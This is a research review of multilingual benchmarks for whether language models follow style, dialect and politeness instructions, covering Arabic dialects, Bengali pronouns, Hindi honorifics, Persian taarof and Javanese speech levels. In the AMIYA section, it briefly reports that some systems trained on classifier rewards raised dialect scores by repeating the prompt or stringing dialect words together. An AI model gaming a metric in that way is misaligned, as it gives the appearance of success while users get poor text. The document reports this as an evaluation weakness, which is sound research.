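*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a multilingual test of style instructions. It has 558 instructions in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They include requirements for content, format and numbers, as well as for style (a tone, an emotion, an academic manner) and situation (such as speaking as a parent to a child). GPT-4o reads each reply and answers a yes-or-no question in English about each requirement.

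Across all kinds of requirement, GPT-4o met 93.6% in English and 90.8% in both Arabic and Swahili. The judge was an earlier version of GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 72B met 90.5% in English, 85.4% in Arabic, 82.3% in Hindi and 40.9% in Swahili. Li and colleagues broke the results down by kind of requirement for three models. Scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the three, hardly differed between languages. In Qwen2.5 72B and the smaller GLM-4 9B, scores for style and situation fell most in lower-resource languages, while scores for format and numbers fell least.

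This is more direct evidence than IFEval can provide that models, at least weaker ones, follow style instructions less well in lower-resource languages. If they still follow format instructions well, a format benchmark will understate the problem. However, XIFBench doesn't include Bengali, French or Spanish. It also doesn't pair each request with its opposite, so a model that always writes neutrally will satisfy one of the sample requirements, a neutral tone, without responding to the instruction. The researchers also removed constraints that depend on features of a particular language, so the test provides little evidence about how models choose between *tu* and *vous* or their counterparts.

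In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers scored pairs of model replies to 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties on a scale from 1 to 5. One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in the user's country. Fluency averaged 4.01, fit with local ways of speaking 3.89 and general tone 3.48. The prompts differed between categories, so the ranking is only suggestive. The ratings also measure whether a reply sounds appropriate and native, which is closer to a model's default style than to how well it follows style instructions.

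For translation, *IFMTBench* (2026) has a model score obedience to style and register instructions from 0 to 5.

### Models as judges

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a paragraph sounds warm or sarcastic, because an ordinary program cannot. They have checked this method mostly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of computational linguistics papers, found 650 that mention model judges but only 33 that use them in multilingual or low-resource work. Many relied on a single judge. The survey also warns that model judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

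In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five LLM judges the same material in up to 20 languages per task, covering 25 languages across all tasks. Every answer was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. The judges' verdicts often changed with the language. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Consistency with the English verdicts was generally highest for European languages and lower for languages such as Arabic and Telugu.

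That figure makes the judges look worse than they were on some tasks. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 97.7% of the time, yet its kappa was only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", chance would produce nearly complete agreement, so a few errors lower kappa sharply. The maths results are more worrying. In ten languages, including Bengali, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers and Llama 3.3 only 64%. A consistent judge also may not be accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge had its highest kappa, 0.55, on an exam where it was right only 56% of the time.

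These tests concern correct answers, and register may be harder or easier to judge. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language inside models, compared formality scores from GPT-4o-mini with human ratings. The correlation was 0.77 in English, 0.80 in German, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With only 30 texts per language, the difference between English and Hebrew could be chance, but the one between English and Russian probably isn't. Russian has plenty of training text, so a model can be a poor judge even in a high-resource language. The model's average scores were close to the human averages in all four languages, which suggests that its errors were mostly random.

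Human checks can also overstate a judge's accuracy. Li and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts in XIFBench 93.0% of the time in Arabic and 92.3% in Swahili. But the annotators saw the judge's notes and verdicts before deciding whether they agreed, and Li and colleagues describe these annotators as non-native speakers of Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. People who cannot easily read a reply are likely to accept a plausible note about it.

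Whitehouse and colleagues compared judges' ratings with those of native speakers and found much lower agreement. The best untrained judge matched the human verdict 59% of the time when choosing the better of two replies or calling a tie. Judges did better when they saw both replies together than when they scored each alone. After training on human ratings, one model agreed with human annotators as much as they agreed with each other.

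### How a weak judge creates or hides a gap

Suppose a share p of replies really follow the instruction. The judge accepts a share a of these good replies and rejects a share b of the bad ones. The score that researchers see is:

observed score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

A judge whose accuracy varies by language can create a false gap in scores or hide a real one. Suppose a model obeys 80% of the time in both English and Bengali. If the judge is right about 95% of good and bad replies in English but only 75% of each in Bengali, the model scores 77% in English and 65% in Bengali, a false gap of 12 points. If the model instead obeys only 60% of the time in Bengali, but a lenient judge accepts 95% of good replies and rejects only half of the bad ones, the Bengali score is also 77%, which hides a real gap of 20 points.

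The control difference responds in another way. Let a and b now be the shares of formal and informal texts that the judge labels correctly, and assume that these shares are the same after both kinds of cue. Then:

observed control difference = true control difference × (a + b − 1)

Even random mistakes by the judge shrink the result, so a language in which the judge is weak will look less controllable than it is.

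Korean is a realistic case because its verb endings mark levels of politeness much as Bengali's do. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Korean assistants for cars and found that model judges confused two neighbouring polite levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Agreement with human annotators was 0.69. If a judge were right about 69% of the texts at either of two levels, a true control difference of 60 points would be measured as 23 points. When Jeong and colleagues added a program that checks the ending of every sentence, agreement rose to 0.94. At that accuracy, the same difference would be measured as 53 points.

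A similar program could check Bengali verbs for *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* forms, or French text for *tu* and *vous*. English has no such forms, so a person or a model still has to judge how formal the text sounds.

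## Asking for dialect in Arabic

Casual Arabic is a separate variety from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), so it is easy to tell when a model has not followed a request for dialect. For example, a user may ask for Egyptian Arabic and receive MSA. Most replies in tests from late 2024 failed in this way. The strongest models of 2025 usually write in dialect on request, but many small open models still reply in MSA.

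These tests measure only the choice of variety, so a stiff, official reply in dialect counts as a success.

### Scoring a reply

AL-QASIDA, the December 2024 study by Robinson and colleagues, covered nine models and the dialects of eight countries: Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. Two classifiers scored each reply. The first estimated how dialectal the text was, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for pure dialect of any kind. The second estimated how likely the text was to come from each country. Multiplying the two gives a score called ADI2:

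ADI2 = P(text is dialectal) × P(text belongs to the requested country)

Suppose a user asks for Egyptian Arabic. The first classifier gives the reply a dialectness of 0.9, and the second gives probabilities of 0.6 for Egypt and 0.3 for Sudan. The score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A reply in MSA with a dialectness of 0.05 would score only 3% with the same country probabilities. A regional version of the score adds the probabilities of neighbouring countries. Egypt and Sudan are both in the Nile Valley, so the first reply would score 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 81%.

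Even a native speaker would not score 100% on ADI2, because it is not simply the percentage of replies in the right dialect. Neighbouring dialects share many sentences. If a sentence is equally good Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian, the second classifier may give each country about a third, so a Syrian who wrote it would score at most 33%. Dialects also share many words with MSA. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), native speakers translated dialogues from MSA into their own dialects, and the results averaged only 0.61 on the same dialectness scale. Translating from MSA may have lowered that figure slightly. Still, an ADI2 of 50% can be a good result, though a score near zero is a poor one.

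### The 2024 results

In the first of two tasks, the user wrote in dialect and the model had to reply in the same dialect. Robinson and colleagues took tweets, song lyrics, travel phrases and encyclopaedic sentences in each dialect and put them into instructions that native speakers had translated, such as "Write a story beginning with this line". Almost all the scores were below 50%. The base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, along with the base version of Command-R+. Command-R+ is made by Cohere, which employed three of the four researchers. GPT-4o scored lower than these models, and SILMA scored lowest, although it was built for Arabic and led a public ranking of Arabic models at the time.

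In the second task, the prompt was in English and specified the dialect. Only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and it did so in only half of the dialects. The post-trained Command models and SILMA scored low. Llama 3.1, the base models and AceGPT, another Arabic model, could not do the task at all.

A low ADI2 score can mean that a model wrote in the wrong dialect or in no dialect. Robinson and colleagues conclude that low scores mostly meant no dialect, because dialectness and ADI2 were highly correlated (0.99 for English prompts and 0.91 for prompts in dialect). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because dialectness is one of the two factors in ADI2 and the two would correlate to some extent whatever the models did. The dialectness scores themselves are more convincing. Most were at or near zero, whereas a model that merely confused Syrian with Jordanian would have scored high.

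One of the researchers also chatted with GPT-4o in Egyptian Arabic. When asked to speak Egyptian, the model started its next reply in dialect but returned to MSA after three words. Two replies later it offered, in MSA, to speak Egyptian from then on. The researcher wasn't satisfied until the seventh reply, and by then had listed some of the MSA words to avoid. GPT-4o could evidently write Egyptian, but a plain request was not enough.

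### Understanding dialect and producing it

Robinson and colleagues found that models understand dialect better than they produce it. Part of their evidence is that translations from dialect into English scored higher than translations from English into dialect. But these scores measure overlap with a single reference translation, and dialects have no standard spelling, so a good translation into dialect can share few words with the reference.

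The human ratings are better evidence. Two native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic rated replies and translations by GPT-4o and Command-R+. Both models usually did what the prompt asked, so they must have understood the dialect in the prompts. Their Arabic was fluent but mostly in the wrong variety.

Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, separate the two abilities more clearly. Four models translated 100 English sentences into Egyptian Arabic, and a human evaluation scored accuracy and dialect independently, each out of 100.

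| Model | Accuracy | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command-R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

EuroLLM conveyed the meaning about as well as the others but often didn't write in Egyptian when asked to. Command-R did much better here than its family did in AL-QASIDA, perhaps because translating a short sentence gives a model fewer chances to drift into MSA than answering an open question does.

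Robinson and colleagues compared human ratings of fluency and dialect and found no significant decline in fluency as replies became more dialectal. They could easily have missed a moderate decline, because they used only 50 prompts per model and few replies were strongly dialectal. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models avoided dialect simply because they wrote it badly.

The models did worse at translating between MSA and dialect, which a user needs for turning a formal letter into a casual message. They often scored no better than if they had left the text unchanged. This was partly because of the test sentences. Some of the "Saudi" ones came from a dataset called FLORES, and in a 2026 follow-up the researchers found that its Saudi text was closer to its MSA text than an ordinary MSA paraphrase would be. These sentences needed so few changes that it was hard to score better than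 an unchanged copy.

### Does post-training make models reluctant?

Robinson and colleagues' main evidence that post-training makes models less likely to use dialect is that the base versions of Command-R and Command-R+ kept to the user's dialect better than the post-trained versions.

This comparison is flawed because base models tend to repeat the prompt, which is already in the right dialect. The researchers removed copies of the prompt before calculating ADI2, but they say the repetition partly explains why human raters also found the base Command-R+ more dialectal. The raters also found its replies less fluent and less likely to do what the user had asked. A base model also has an easier task, since it only continues text that is already in dialect.

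Llama 3.1 seems to count against the theory, since its post-trained version did as well as its base version. But that result looks less secure after the follow-up, *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a competition to improve dialect in language models. The organisers chose the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline because it had done relatively well in AL-QASIDA. This time it averaged 11.1% in Egyptian, 10.2% in Moroccan and less than 2% in Palestinian, Syrian and Saudi. The new test had more translation and some new prompts, but even on travel phrases turned into instructions by the old method, Llama reached only 27% in Egyptian and about 1% in Saudi.

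The organisers warn that scores can depend on whether a model receives a prompt as plain text or in the chat format that marks who is speaking, and that AL-QASIDA did not account for this. If Llama received plain text in 2024, it may have continued in the user's dialect, as a base model would. Its good score would then be weak evidence about the assistant that people use. This is a guess, and running both formats side by side would show whether it is right.

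The competition provides firmer evidence that post-training can make models use more dialect. A team from the National University of Singapore trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to translate between dialects, then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that a classifier labelled as the right dialect. The second step raised the model's average ADI2 from 0.6% to 56.0% in Egyptian and from 32.0% to 68.5% in Moroccan.

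The gain came with a loss of fluency. The team's main entry, a Llama model trained on the same kind of rewards, had the highest ADI2 in the competition, 70.1% in Moroccan, but a native speaker rated its Moroccan replies 1.43 out of 5 for fluency on average. An entry from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which had been trained further on dialect text and then on instructions, scored 56.9% on ADI2 but 3.20 for fluency. According to Robinson and colleagues, some systems earned high scores by repeating the prompt or stringing dialect words together. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations instead of retraining them, and ADI2 in Moroccan again rose while a judge's ratings of quality fell. A high ADI2 is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone has also read the replies.

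Post-training clearly affects how much dialect a model uses, but the evidence that ordinary post-training reduces dialect use comes from only one family of models and from a comparison that favours the base versions.

### Examples in the prompt

An easier remedy is to show the model examples. Robinson and colleagues gave Command-R+ five sample requests, each with a reply in the target dialect, before the real one. ADI2 rose in both tasks and for every type of text.

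Five short replies cannot teach a model a dialect, so Command-R+ must already have learned more of the dialect than its output without examples showed. The examples also make the task easier, because the model can imitate a sample as well as follow an instruction. A prompt in dialect already contains such a sample, which may explain why the number of examples was more strongly correlated with ADI2 when the request was in English (0.32) than when it was in dialect (0.12).

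Writing to the model in strong dialect is a less reliable way to get a dialectal reply. The dialectness of prompts and replies correlated at only 0.31. The model hardly ever replied in dialect to prompts close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but it often replied in MSA to heavily dialectal prompts.

The researchers tried the examples only on Command-R+, the weakest of the three models in their follow-up analysis. The method also requires the user to write five good replies in the dialect, which many people who would want the help can't do, such as employees writing to customers in another country.

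### Naming the dialect to newer models

Jon and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction by asking models to translate the same English sentences first into "Arabic" and then into a named country's dialect. Only the instruction changed, so the comparison resembles a control difference. The results for GPT-4.1 mini are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

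| Target | Asked for "Arabic" | Asked for the named variety |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 16.4 |

Naming the dialect made a large difference in Egyptian and Syrian. People rated a sample of the same model's Egyptian at 96 out of 100 for dialect, so the low BLEU scores badly understate how well it complied. The Omani score probably fell more because of the references than because of the model. They may contain a lot of standard Arabic, since text written for the plain "Arabic" request matched them better than it matched the MSA references. Several other multilingual models often wrote MSA even when the prompt named a dialect. Jon and colleagues caution that the models may have seen the test sentences in training.

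Al Kautsar and colleagues set a harder task. Each model received a short dialogue in MSA and had to add one line, either in MSA or in the dialect of one of 13 countries. When asked for dialect, the model had to depart from the dialogue's register.

They scored the lines in two ways. GPT-5 rated quality from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, so a 4 became 0.75. GlotLID, a language identification program, assigned each line a language code, and the second score is the percentage of lines whose code exactly matched the one for the requested country. The table shows this percentage for GPT-5, ALLaM (an Arabic model with 7 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion).

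| Country | GPT-5 | ALLaM 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 98.8% | 66.0% | 18.2% |
| Egypt | 90.8% | 81.6% | 68.2% |
| Tunisia | 89.3% | 60.4% | 8.4% |
| Syria | 73.3% | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Lebanon | 72.9% | 66.4% | 27.9% |
| Palestine | 61.0% | 41.1% | 21.1% |
| Jordan | 55.2% | 43.3% | 17.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 51.1% | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Algeria | 4.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Libya, Sudan, UAE, Yemen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
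| All 13 countries | 45.4% | 36.3% | 16.4% |

The zeros come mostly from GlotLID's labels, which do not match national borders. It often labelled clearly colloquial lines for the United Arab Emirates as Najdi, a variety from central Saudi Arabia. If any dialect from the right region counts as correct, the overall figures rise to about 73% for GPT-5, 60% for ALLaM and 31% for Gemma. GPT-5 reaches 93% in North Africa, so GlotLID must have labelled most of its Algerian lines as the dialect of a neighbouring country.

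Even on this more generous count, the models differ widely. Gemma failed about two-thirds of the time, and some models built for Arabic did worse. Hala, a 9-billion-parameter Arabic model, matched the requested dialect's code in 1.6% of cases. It also scored highest on requests for MSA, 87.4% against GPT-5's 71.8%, so it seems to have written MSA almost regardless of the request.

The quality ratings are less informative. For lines in dialect, GPT-5 averaged 0.956, ALLaM 0.817 and Gemma 0.604. Hala still received 0.612, so a line could get a fair rating without being in the requested dialect. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it rated its own lines. In a translation task from the same study, it gave its own dialect translations 4.53 out of 5 and the native speakers' reference translations only 3.86. Either GPT-5 writes these dialects better than native speakers do, or its ratings are biased toward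 its own style. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not grade its own work, was rated 0.924 and matched the requested code slightly more often than GPT-5, in 50.5% of cases.

Al Kautsar and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on dialogues from their dataset. Its match rate rose from 18% to 56% in Moroccan but fell from 68% to 51% in Egyptian, and the average over all countries hardly changed. Training on many dialects at once may strengthen the distinctive ones and make others less distinct.

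The data company Perle tested the newest models on Saudi Arabic in a small study, *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026). It put 31 questions in Saudi dialect, mostly about what local expressions mean, to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. The models' average scores were low, between 43% and 53%, partly because the researchers had revised or thrown out questions that a model answered perfectly. Human scorers recorded 466 errors, of which only 21 were for drifting into MSA, English or another unsuitable variety. GPT-5.6 made none of those 21.

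This suggests that outright failure to use the dialect has become less common, but the count of such failures is probably too low. The largest category, with 37% of the errors, combines wrong register with misleading explanations, and the example given is a Saudi idiom explained in flawless MSA.

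## Choosing the level of politeness in Bengali and similar languages

Unlike Arabic, Bengali marks casual and formal address mainly through the pronoun for "you" and its verb. In the Bengali test mentioned earlier, most of the 12 models, all from 2024 and 2025, were too polite far more often than too familiar. But models tend towards the casual level in Javanese and towards directness in Persian, although both languages also have elaborate politeness. Most of the evidence comes from inference tasks, in which no user specifies the level of politeness.

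### From a situation to a pronoun

BanglaSocialBench, the test by Sijan and colleagues, has 1,719 multiple-choice questions written by native speakers in Bangladesh. Of these, 590 ask which pronoun (*apni*, *tumi* or *tui*) one person would use to address another. Another 392 ask for a title or kinship term, 345 are puzzles about family relationships, and 392 are about social customs, such as how to turn down an invitation.

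One pronoun question, written in Bengali, describes a mother angrily asking her teenage son about his studies. The model answers with a single letter to indicate how she would conventionally address him in urban Bangladesh. She is older than her son and close to him, which rules out *apni*. *Tumi* suits polite address to someone younger, *tui* suits intimacy with a child, and her anger makes *tui* more likely. If the annotators accepted both, either would be correct, while *apni* would be an over-polite error.

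In another question, an elderly deputy director angrily tells a middle-aged assistant director about new rules for checking passports. The speaker is again older and angry, but a government office requires more formality than a home, which suggests *apni*, so a simple rule based on age or anger would fail.

Sijan and colleagues varied the setting, the speakers' relative ages, their genders, the tone and the purpose of the remark. Two annotators labelled each question and could add a second acceptable pronoun. Their agreement on the best pronoun, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 for everyday social encounters to 0.79 for hospital scenes, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

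The chance score of 42.2% mentioned earlier reflects the mix of pronoun questions, of which 433 have one acceptable answer and 157 have two:

chance score = (433/590) × 1/3 + (157/590) × 2/3 = 42.2%

The main results combine pronouns with titles and kinship terms, which have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The models scored between 46% and 81% on this combined measure. The pronoun column below is calculated from the error counts used in the paper's statistical tests.

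| Model | All address terms | Pronouns only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2% | about 85% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | about 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.5% | about 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.4% | about 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.8% | about 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | about 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | about 61% |

Gemma 3 27B does as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on pronouns and worse only on titles and kinship terms. The combined score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model chooses between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*.

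Some kinship terms also depend on religion. A father's sister, for example, is *fupu* in Muslim families and *pishi* in Hindu ones. Of the 12 models, 11 erred mostly in one direction when they used a term from the wrong community. According to the paper's text, they used Muslim terms for Hindu families, but the caption of its results table defines the larger group of errors as Hindu terms used for Muslim families, so the direction is unclear.

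### Errors towards *apni*

Most models made significantly more errors that were too polite than errors that were not polite enough, in the statistical sense. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B were among those that often defaulted to *apni*, the formal "you". Sijan and colleagues suspect this is because the Bengali training data is mostly formal text.

The significance test assumes that the two kinds of error are equally likely by chance, but their chances depend on the mix of correct answers, since a model cannot be too polite where *apni* is right or too familiar where *tui* is right. This probably doesn't explain the result. The questions divide almost evenly between speaking to someone older, younger or the same age, so the models had plenty of opportunities to be too familiar but rarely were.

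The speakers' relative ages and the setting affected the error rate in all 12 models. Errors were most common when an elder addressed someone younger and in informal settings, and less common in offices and universities. Tone made a significant difference in only two models, the purpose of the remark in one, and gender in none.

The concentration of errors in elder-to-younger conversations follows from the model's overuse of *apni*, since these are the situations where *apni* is most often wrong. The model's accuracy when a junior addresses a boss may also come more from this overuse than from an understanding of rank.

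These questions state the relationship between the people involved, so a model that has a mother address her child as *apni* has not used that information correctly. Defaulting to *apni* can still be sensible when a prompt gives no information about the people, because being too polite usually offends less than being too familiar.

### When two pronouns are acceptable

The 157 questions with two acceptable answers show whether a model's probabilities reflect variation in usage. Sijan and colleagues obtained the probabilities that six models assigned to the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gave 0.45 to *tumi*, 0.45 to *tui* and 0.10 to *apni*, its highest probability would be 0.45, and it would be treating *tumi* and *tui* as equally plausible.

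Five of the six models put nearly all the probability on one pronoun. The median probability of their top choice was 1.00, the same as on questions with only one acceptable answer. Llama 3 8B had a median of 0.54. It also scored lowest on address terms, so its lower median may reflect poor knowledge of these terms more than sensitivity to variation.

The five confident models were not necessarily wrong, since the prompt required a one-letter answer and either acceptable pronoun counted as correct. However, a user who regenerates a reply hoping for a warmer or more distant version will probably get the same pronoun again, even where Bengali speakers would accept another.

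### What the questions leave untested

These questions test inference from context. None specifies which pronoun to use, so they cannot show whether the model would use *tui* if a user asked for it.

One could test this directly by asking a model for the same message three times, once with each pronoun, and checking every pronoun and verb. The control difference for *tui* would be the share of *tui* forms after a request for *tui* minus the share after a request for *apni*.

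The results also apply only to standard colloquial Bengali in Bangladesh. The benchmark leaves out regional varieties such as Sylheti and Chittagonian, which have different address customs.

### Respect for people in the third person

Bengali and Hindi also require a writer to decide how much respect to show people who are merely mentioned. In Hindi, "she is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with respect and *vah chikitsak hai* without it. Bengali has a similar choice between *tini* and *se*, with matching verbs.

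In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between honorific and plain forms in about 10,000 Wikipedia articles each in Bengali and Hindi, almost all about people. They used GPT-4o to label the pronouns and verbs in each article's first paragraph as honorific or plain. It found honorific forms in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

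Native speakers checked 100 articles in each language. GPT-4o agreed with them on 93% of the Hindi articles (a kappa of 0.78) but only 85% of the Bengali ones (a kappa of 0.47). The human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.97 in Hindi and 0.89 in Bengali), so the task was not especially ambiguous. In Bengali, GPT-4o missed about 15% of the honorific articles but rarely labelled a plain one as honorific. One possible reason for the misses is that the respectful and plain words for "his" or "her" differ only by a nasal sign, and the annotation guidelines say that writers use the two interchangeably. The true share of honorific articles in Bengali is therefore probably higher than 86.6%.

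Honorific use also depended on the subject of the article. Articles about famous people tended to use honorifics, while those about infamous people and children tended to use plain forms. In Hindi, about 82% of the articles about men used honorifics, compared with 68% of those about women. The gap was much smaller in Bengali, at 88% and 85%. A model that faithfully copied Hindi Wikipedia would therefore use honorifics less often for women than for men.

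Mukherjee and colleagues then had six models write paragraphs about named people. The models wrote some paragraphs directly in Hindi or Bengali and others in English, which were then translated. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs that GPT-4o labelled as using honorific forms.

| Source of text | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated |
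|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 49.8 | 79.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 | 63.2 | 92.9 | 64.0 |
| Krutrim-2 | 97.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.8 | 61.2 | 56.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.8 | 35.2 | 17.9 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 27.3 | 46.5 | 72.9 | 49.9 |
| Wikipedia | 86.6 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

When the paper compares the models with Wikipedia, it swaps the two baselines, giving 86.6% for Hindi and 77.9% for Bengali. Its data tables have them the other way round, as above. The paper concludes that most models use more honorifics than Bengali Wikipedia when they write directly, but with the correct baseline, only three of the six do so for named people. The swap also makes GPT-4o's translations about named people appear 30 points below Hindi Wikipedia, when the gap is 22.

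Four of the six models exceeded the Bengali Wikipedia baseline when the prompt gave no name. But these prompts asked for an invented character, while the Wikipedia articles were mostly about real, well-known people. A storyteller may reasonably refer to characters differently than an encyclopaedia does, so Wikipedia is a weak standard for this task.

Translation had a larger and more consistent effect. Every model used fewer honorifics than Wikipedia when it translated a paragraph about a named person. Llama 3.1 used them in nearly all the Bengali it wrote directly but in only half of its translations. English "he" and "she" don't indicate the level of respect, so the model has to choose one when it translates. It may follow the English too closely and use the plain form.

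Models can evidently be too polite in one Bengali task and not polite enough in another. GPT-4o did fairly well at choosing a word for "you" in described situations, but it used honorifics in fewer than half of its Bengali translations about named people. When native speakers were asked how they would write about a sample of the same people for a general audience, they preferred honorifics 91% of the time.

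### Persian ritual politeness

Persian *taarof* is ritual politeness involving offers, refusals and modesty. If an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger that the ride is free, the passenger should normally insist on paying. A passenger who just replies with a friendly "thank you" would sound polite in English, but would be taking a ritual offer literally.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play situations. About 70% called for taarof, and in the rest it would have been out of place. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behaviour, and its judgements matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. With English prompts that mentioned Iran, the models behaved as expected in 34% to 42% of the situations that called for taarof, but in 76% to 93% of the others.

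The high scores partly reflect the models' directness, since a model that never used taarof would do well wherever taarof was wrong. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives a rough equivalent of the control difference. On this measure, a model that combined the best score of each kind would reach only 35 points, compared with 73 for native Persian speakers and 24 for people with no Iranian background.

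An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations of politeness. In many replies, the model accepted an offer at once or thanked someone for a compliment without playing it down. In Bengali, by contrast, the typical mistake was choosing too respectful a form.

The language of the prompt accounts for part of this. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the situations into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points, so the models must have known more about taarof than they had shown in English. The Bengali test used only Bengali prompts, so comparing its results with the Persian scores from English prompts can't separate the effect of culture from the effect of prompt language.

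Twelve examples in the prompt also raised Llama 3's accuracy where taarof was expected, from 37% to 58%. Further training on preferred and rejected replies raised it to 79%, close to native speakers' 82%. Accuracy in the other situations rose too, from 63% to 70%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything.

### Four levels in Javanese

Javanese is closer to Bengali because it also has a graded system, but its levels change much more of the vocabulary. *Ngoko* is the casual level, *Ngoko Alus* adds respectful words to it, *Krama* is formal, and *Krama Alus* is the most respectful. "Eat" is *mangan* in Ngoko, *nedha* in Krama and *dhahar* in the two Alus levels.

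In *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 160 situations, each with two speakers, such as a teacher and a student. The models wrote one line for each speaker, and a classifier checked whether each line used the expected honorific level.

The models were right in 41% to 49% of cases for the first speaker and 55% to 60% for the second. Because the expected answers were unevenly distributed, a model that always wrote Ngoko would have been right 43.1% of the time for the first speaker and 60.6% for the second, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four levels. No model beat the 60.6% figure, and the two that beat 43.1% did so by margins small enough to be chance. Adding an explanation of when to use each level hardly helped.

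When models write Javanese, they tend to err towards the casual level, Ngoko, which is the opposite of the Bengali pattern. Farhansyah and colleagues attribute this to the predominance of Ngoko in existing Javanese text.

GPT-4o's conversations stayed mostly at the bottom of the politeness scale, but when it had to label sentences, its labels clustered at both ends. It chose Krama Alus about as often as Ngoko, although the collection contained fewer than half as many Krama Alus sentences as Ngoko ones. It never chose Ngoko Alus.

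### When the prompt names the level

Farhansyah and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite sentences from one named Javanese politeness level to another. This is much closer to an explicit style request, because the model does not have to infer the level from age or rank.

BLEU measures the word overlap between each rewrite and a reference sentence, as in the Arabic translation tests. Neighbouring politeness levels share many words, so even an unchanged sentence can score well. The table therefore includes the score for copying the original.

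| Requested change | Unchanged sentence | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Krama to Ngoko | 10.0 | 36.8 |
| Krama Alus to Ngoko | 8.2 | 29.9 |
| Ngoko to Krama | 10.1 | 22.9 |
| Ngoko to Krama Alus | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| Ngoko to Ngoko Alus | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| Krama Alus to Krama | 31.4 | 25.6 |

GPT-4o's output scored better than the unchanged sentence in nine of the 12 possible changes of level, so naming the level affected what it wrote. It did best when moving down to Ngoko and failed at some of the smaller changes, which should alter only a few words. A user who wants a slightly more respectful message may therefore get worse results than one who asks for a complete change of level.

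In one example, GPT-4o only partly followed an instruction to rewrite a Ngoko sentence in Krama Alus. The original tells someone that their hair smells nice and asks what shampoo they use. GPT-4o replaced the casual "your" with the respectful *panjenengan* and used a politer word for "what". But it kept the plain words *rambut* ("hair") and *nganggo* ("use") where the reference has *rikma* and *ngagem*, which a check of the pronoun alone would have missed.

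The five open models scored below 2 on every rewrite, far lower than the unchanged sentences would have scored. Some replies were in Indonesian or had little to do with the original, so the models probably failed at every level requested because their Javanese was poor.

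## Default style in generated text, translation and real conversations

Most people who ask a model for text or a translation don't mention register, so they get its default style, which can differ sharply between languages. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) found that when Google's Gemma 3 27B translated English small talk without a style instruction, 68% of its scorable Hindi was formal, compared with none of its Dutch. When a short instruction named the register, the model complied 95% of the time on average across eight languages. An unusual default therefore doesn't prove that a model is hard to control, and most studies of default style don't test whether models follow style instructions.

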